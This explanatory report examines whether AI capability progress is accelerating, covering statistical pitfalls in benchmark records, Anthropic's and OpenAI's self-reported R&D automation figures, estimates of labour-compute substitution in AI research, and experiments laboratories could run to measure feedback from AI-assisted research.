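The expected best score rises with the number of models released. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 models is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the expected best of 100 is 2.51. Suppose the average model improves by 8 points a year, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the number of releases rises from 10 one year to 100 the next. The year's best score then rises by about 13 points, 5 of which come from having more models. If releases stay at 100 a year, the gain returns to 8 points the year after.

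Developers build on their previous work, so real models are not independent draws, and this example probably exaggerates the effect. Chance also cannot account for most of the 17 records in Epoch AI's ECI data. In a random sequence without any progress, the nth model has a probability of 1/n of being the best so far. Adding these probabilities for 149 models gives 5.6 expected records.

Records have also become more frequent. There were three in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, including those two models, while reasoning models set 13 between September 2024 and June 2026. A fit that counts each record once therefore gives more weight to the recent period. For the April 2026 report, Epoch AI also tried filling the gaps between records with daily interpolated values, and the report's main conclusions held.

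Release dates add another distortion. If developers cut the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from nine months to three over a year, the public record shows 18 months of progress in 12. Longer safety testing would have the opposite effect and could hide a real speed-up.

The frontier can accelerate even when no laboratory does. If laboratory A starts at 130 points and gains 8 a year, while B starts at 120 and gains 15, B overtakes A after 17 months, and the frontier's growth rises from 8 to 15 points a year. In general, the maximum of several straight lines can only bend upwards. Totals can speed up in a similar way. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three-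 to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

A single early outlier can also greatly change the estimated acceleration. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and by April 2024 the record had risen only to 127.6, a rate of 1.3 points a year. Over the next ten and a half months, the record among non-reasoning models rose at 11 points a year. But the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. If its true score was 121, the earlier rate was about 6 points a year, and the speed-up was less than twofold instead of more than eightfold.

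The latest report of an acceleration is METR's November 2026 assessment of one company, Anthropic, based on internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

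Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by 22.4 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is a 1.7-fold speed-up, close to Anthropic's own figure. But the second period ends on the day of a new record. Anthropic had not beaten that score in Epoch AI's data by 1 September, and extending the second period by those 12 weeks reduces the speed-up to 1.3-fold.

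### Why progress might have sped up

A feedback loop could cause acceleration, but it is unlikely to have caused the 2024 speed-up. In a forum comment, Popst argues that the ECI trend steepened at least 18 months before AI coding tools made researchers noticeably faster. The 18-month figure is only Popst's impression, but Cunningham and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that engineers had become faster as late as February 2025.

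New training methods fit the timing better. Developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best where software can check them. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. WeirdML is also a programming test, but it allows only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI says developers had not trained for. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Reasoning can't explain why the records set by non-reasoning models also rose faster after April 2024, though that speedup may not be real if GPT-4's score is too high.

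Spending on the new methods could have caused a temporary speed-up. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth in task length will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share would reach 100% in less than three years, after which it could grow no faster than the total. The trend should become less steep again if this explanation is right, and keep getting steeper if feedback is growing stronger. The public ECI record showed neither change up to June 2026.

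Feedback is a more plausible cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae calls this share very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Even an accurate share would not show whether the feedback loop meets the condition for sustaining itself.

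Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

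## What data on individual laboratories can support

Comparisons between laboratories could help separate the effects of compute, staff and better algorithms, because laboratories expand at different rates. But only a handful work at the frontier, and outsiders have to guess most of their spending. Such data can show how fast capability has grown, and whether that growth has sped up if the change in rate is large. They can't yet give a precise compute slope or show whether AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

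### Whether researchers can replace compute

The condition r·f > 1 treats research effort as a single quantity, but research requires both labour, from people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. Automation would make labour abundant while the number of chips stayed much the same. How much that would help research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In a laboratory that minimises its costs, σ is the percentage rise in compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

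Economists often combine two inputs with a formula in which σ is constant. With X for research compute, L for labour and equal weight on both, it is

effort = (½·X^s + ½·L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table shows what happens in an invented laboratory that starts with one unit of each input and then adds only labour.

| Labour multiplied by | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
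|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and here no amount of labour can more than double the effort. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and effort can grow without limit. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions under which progress accelerates without limit when AI can do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, this happens when r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

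### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu built a panel of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. DeepMind's record starts in 2014 and OpenAI's in 2016, but Anthropic has only three years of data and DeepSeek two. They had to construct every variable from incomplete sources:

| Quantity | How they built it | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers' share of staff stayed constant |
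| Training compute | Epoch AI's figures, added up over each laboratory's models in a year | A year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | OpenAI's reported spending ratio for 2024 applies to every laboratory and year |
| Wages | Some accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Salary is a constant 40% of total pay |
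| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each laboratory probably used | Renting costs about as much as owning |

If laboratories minimise costs, the formula for effort implies

ln(X/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of compute per employee against the relative price of labour, both in logarithms, is therefore σ. Whitfill and Wu estimate it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for errors in the data. Taken literally, this means that if wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory will use six times as much compute per employee.

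Their second model assumes that what matters is the number of experiments at close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. With T for training compute, the equation becomes

ln(X/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1 − σ)·ln T + constant.

In this version, σ is estimated at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

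The two results differ because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest AI models need five times as much of it, an experiment costs 2.5 times as much. In both economic models, wages made up a falling share of spending. The inputs look like substitutes if spending shifted towards compute, which was getting cheaper, and like complements if it shifted towards frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive.

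### Why the panel can't choose between them

The regressions include a constant for each laboratory but none for each year. The baseline estimate is therefore close to a ratio of two growth rates, as in Huxley's law. Compute per employee rose about 2.6 times as fast as the relative price of labour. Anything else that made laboratories train larger models, such as investors' enthusiasm for scaling, also raises the estimate. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that much of the variation comes from firms scaling up their training compute. Year effects would remove this shared trend, but laboratories rent similar chips at similar prices, so most of the remaining variation would probably come from the wage estimates.

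A further problem with the second model is that training compute appears on both sides of the equation, because research compute is always one-third of training compute. Subtracting training compute from both sides leaves a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute, so an estimate near zero only means that headcount hardly varied with relative prices once training compute was held fixed. The model's close fit (R² = 0.98) is also partly due to having training compute on both sides. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" because they in effect assume that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The one-third ratio is doubtful too. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute, which would mean that everything else took more than nine times as much.

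Their alternative regressions leave the baseline result less secure than the second one:

| Version | Baseline σ | Frontier-experiment σ |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

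Whitfill and Wu describe the pattern as qualitatively the same throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

A commenter on an early online version pointed out that the method implies OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The reply was that an error by a constant factor only changes the constant in the equation. That is correct, but an underestimate that grew over the decade would bias σ, because relative prices also changed steadily.

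Another commenter doubted that laboratories minimise costs at all. The commenter guessed that Anthropic would gain much more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. In reply, Whitfill and Wu accepted that hiring quickly may be costly and that large buyers of chips may get discounts, either of which would break the link between prices and σ.

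The objection that most changes the argument is that better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If they do, the same chips can support both more AI researchers and more experiments. Both inputs then grow together, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1, whatever σ is. Whitfill and Wu agreed, but replied that the objection fails if useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. A laboratory could avoid that bottleneck, at least for a while, by not making its largest models any larger.

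Better algorithms also affect the baseline estimate, because they made the price of useful compute fall faster than the rental price. If wages rose by 35% a year relative to rental prices and algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a measured σ of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of about 1.3.

If the baseline were correctly specified, adding training compute should not have moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10. The change is evidence against the baseline, but both models could be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

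### How small a difference a panel can detect

Better figures would not be enough if the panel itself is too small. Kirkley derives a limit that an analyst can calculate before fitting anything. Two slopes are too close to tell apart, by any method, if they differ by less than

2/√S,

where S is the usable variation in size relative to the noise. If the noise is independent from year to year, we get S by taking each unit's deviations in log size from its own average, squaring them, adding them up over all units and years, and dividing by the variance of the noise. In a snapshot each unit appears only once, so S is zero and the limit is infinite.

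The same calculation works for capability scores that rise in a straight line with log compute. Consider an invented panel of four laboratories over five years. Two increase their training compute 3.7-fold a year and two 6.7-fold. In natural logarithms, their growth rates are 0.3 below and 0.3 above that of fivefold growth. The true compute slope is 6.5 ECI points per natural-log unit, or 15 per tenfold increase, and each year's score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. (The interval around GPT-4's score implies an error of about that size.)

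Over five years, the squared deviations from the middle year add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so a laboratory whose log compute grows by g a year contributes 10·g². The four laboratories together contribute 107, so S is 107/9 ≈ 11.9, and the limit is 0.6 points per natural-log unit.

That looks precise, but the slope absorbs any progress the laboratories share. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year at all four, the fitted slope will be around 10.8 instead of 6.5. Year effects remove the shared progress, but they also remove the shared growth in compute. Only the differences of 0.3 remain, so

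S = 4 × 10 × 0.3² / 9 = 0.4,

and the limit rises to 3.2, half of the true slope. The panel could show that compute matters, but not by how much. Two standard errors either side of the true slope run from about 8 to 22 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is about as wide as the range of slopes, 7 to 20, that left the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration so uncertain.

The table gives the limit for other panels with the same noise and with year effects.

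| Panel | Smallest detectable difference, points per natural-log unit |
|---|---|
| 4 laboratories, 5 years, growth rates 0.3 from average | 3.2 |
| 4 laboratories, 5 years, growth rates 0.6 from average | 1.6 |
| 4 laboratories, 10 years, growth rates 0.3 from average | 1.1 |
| 40 laboratories, 5 years, growth rates 0.3 from average | 1.0 |
| 3 laboratories, 5 years, growing 5-, 5- and 7-fold a year | 6.9 |

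The last row uses Epoch AI's estimates of compute growth at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI. Compute at these laboratories grew at such similar rates that a five-year panel could not reliably distinguish a slope of 6.5 from zero. Doubling the years of data helps almost as much as including ten times as many laboratories, because differences in growth rates widen the gaps in compute over time. But estimating a single slope from a ten-year panel would require assuming that the slope stayed the same through the arrival of reasoning models.

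The invented panel is much better at measuring progress over time. It would estimate the average yearly rise in scores to within about one point. It could also detect a change of about 6.4 points a year between the first and last years' rates, slightly less than the speed-up from 8 to 15 points a year that Epoch AI found. Both measurements would work even if the laboratories all grew at the same rate, but they wouldn't show what caused the progress.

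### When a lead lasts

Noise is probably correlated from year to year, since a laboratory that finds a better method may stay ahead until its rivals copy it. A permanent lead does not bias the estimated effect of compute, because the laboratory's own constant absorbs it, but a lead that comes and goes over several years can look like an effect of compute.

In Kirkley's other main case, deviations follow a random walk, so each year's change adds to the last. If the yearly steps have a standard deviation of 3 points, the invented panel's limit with year effects rises from 3.2 to 5. Persistence usually makes the problem worse, but steps of 1 point would lower the limit to 1.7.

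For incomes in American metropolitan areas, deviations behave much like a random walk. Over 51 years of data, assuming independent noise would have made the within-city exponent look six times as precise as it was. Even with 381 areas, distinguishing between theories whose exponents differ by 0.05 takes about 20 years of data with the best possible method and nearly 40 with the standard one.

Good results can also make a laboratory larger, because a successful model attracts revenue and investment that pay for more compute, much as high incomes make a city larger by attracting migrants. A longer panel would not remove the resulting bias.

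### What laboratories report about themselves

Laboratories have much better data on their own research than outsiders do, and they began to publish some of it in 2026. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution system has gaps and some of the lines not attributed to Claude are also machine-generated. Anthropic leaders' estimate of 90% or more includes scripts and experimental code.

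The share of code written by AI does not measure research speed. It can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow even if research keeps accelerating. If writing code takes half a researcher's time, doing all of it instantly would only double the researcher's output. Anthropic has found that human review of code has become a bottleneck. Its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

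In September, Anthropic added the R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5.

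The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. This meant that neither model graded its own findings, but both could share a tendency to overrate AI's contribution.

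The rise from 1% to 26% also depends on where the boundary between levels lies. Suppose the degree of automation is normally distributed across tasks, and its average rises by the same amount every six months. If the share of tasks above the boundary goes from 1% to 26% in the first six months, it will reach 85% after another six and nearly 100% after that. The series would seem to speed up and then level off, even though automation had advanced steadily.

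OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write research code, but this is hard to interpret without the starting share. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would leave the company's research effort almost unchanged, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would transform it. The share also depends on what else the company does with its chips. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI's September update on automating research disclosed that the company had paused some of its training. If training counts as research compute, such a pause would raise the share even if the AI systems did not change.

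| Series | What it measures | Who measured or rated it | Comparable across laboratories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of production lines attributed to Claude | Anthropic's attribution system | No, because coding practices and attribution methods differ |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research work at each level of automation | A Claude model, using Claude's findings | Not yet, because the tasks and the rater are Anthropic's own |
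| OpenAI's research compute | Growth in the share going to AI systems that write research code | OpenAI | No, without the starting share and a common definition of research compute |

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic believes other laboratories could reproduce its index with their own data and outside validation. For a fair comparison, the laboratories would also need the same rater and a similar mix of tasks.

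### The figures that would help most

Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, which they consider one of the most important gaps in the available data. If laboratories spend efficiently, growth in research effort is the average growth of these inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending.

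An invented example shows why the division matters. A laboratory spends 30% of its budget on staff, which grows 2.5-fold a year, 50% on experimental compute, which grows 3.3-fold, and 20% on running AI researchers, whose compute grows 20-fold. Its research effort grows about 4.4-fold a year. An analyst who leaves out the AI researchers will calculate threefold growth. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the analyst will put the return to research, r, at 1.0 instead of 0.75. (This assumes steady growth, which is unlikely to last when one input grows 20-fold a year.)

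The same spending data would also help estimate E, the percentage rise in research effort per 1% rise in capability. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by a measure of the value of better models relative to more copies. Earlier research implies that this measure is 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI's exponential scale, so one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 16 to 35% more copies. With those values, E would reach their threshold of about 0.15 only if at least half of all research spending went to running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share. Anthropic has said that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, but calculating their share of spending would require knowing their cost.

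*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers divide their time. Both would be easier to compare across laboratories than lines of code.

### Experiments inside a laboratory

Spending records can't separate the effects of staff and compute when both grow together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest randomly varying how many researchers and how much experimental compute teams get. Since this would be expensive, a laboratory could instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

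Together, the three answers would indicate σ. If doubling each input separately would multiply progress by 1.3 and doubling both would multiply it by 2, the inputs are complements, because 1.3 × 1.3 is less than 2. If each separate doubling would instead multiply progress by 1.5, the inputs are substitutes. But managers would have to guess very accurately, because in the invented laboratory at the start of this section, doubling labour raises effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. A tenfold increase in labour would be much more informative, because effort would rise 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if σ is 2. Only AI labour is likely to be cheap enough for a trial on that scale.

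Other trials would address different unknowns:

| Data or experiment | What it would identify |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Spending on each research input over time | Growth of research effort and, with the row above, r |
| Giving researchers models of different capability at random | E, if the trial measures completed research |
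| Comparing old and new algorithms at several scales | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does |
| Varying staff and compute at random | σ, and how much extra effort speeds up progress |
| Testing whether findings from small training runs hold in large ones | Which of Whitfill and Wu's two models is closer to the truth |

A trial should compare AI models that are several ECI points apart. A one-point gap would raise researchers' productivity by 16% at the threshold of 0.15 and by 9% at the estimated 0.087, and these gains would be too close to distinguish in a small trial. An eight-point gap would make researchers 3.3 times as productive at the threshold and twice as productive at the estimate.

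Neither a short trial nor a comparison of laboratories can measure how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). But a trial that doubled both staff and compute would give an estimate of λ, the effect of effort on the speed of progress. Since r = λ/β, dividing λ by an estimate of r from several years of spending and efficiency data would give β. For example, if doubling both inputs made progress 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.6, and if r were 1, β would also be about 0.6. Both estimates could be too high, because doubling one team's resources may lead to less duplicated work than doubling a whole field's.

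Outside researchers could run some of these experiments with small models. Testing whether the results hold at the frontier requires enough compute for a frontier training run, so it would depend on the cooperation of the few companies that have it.
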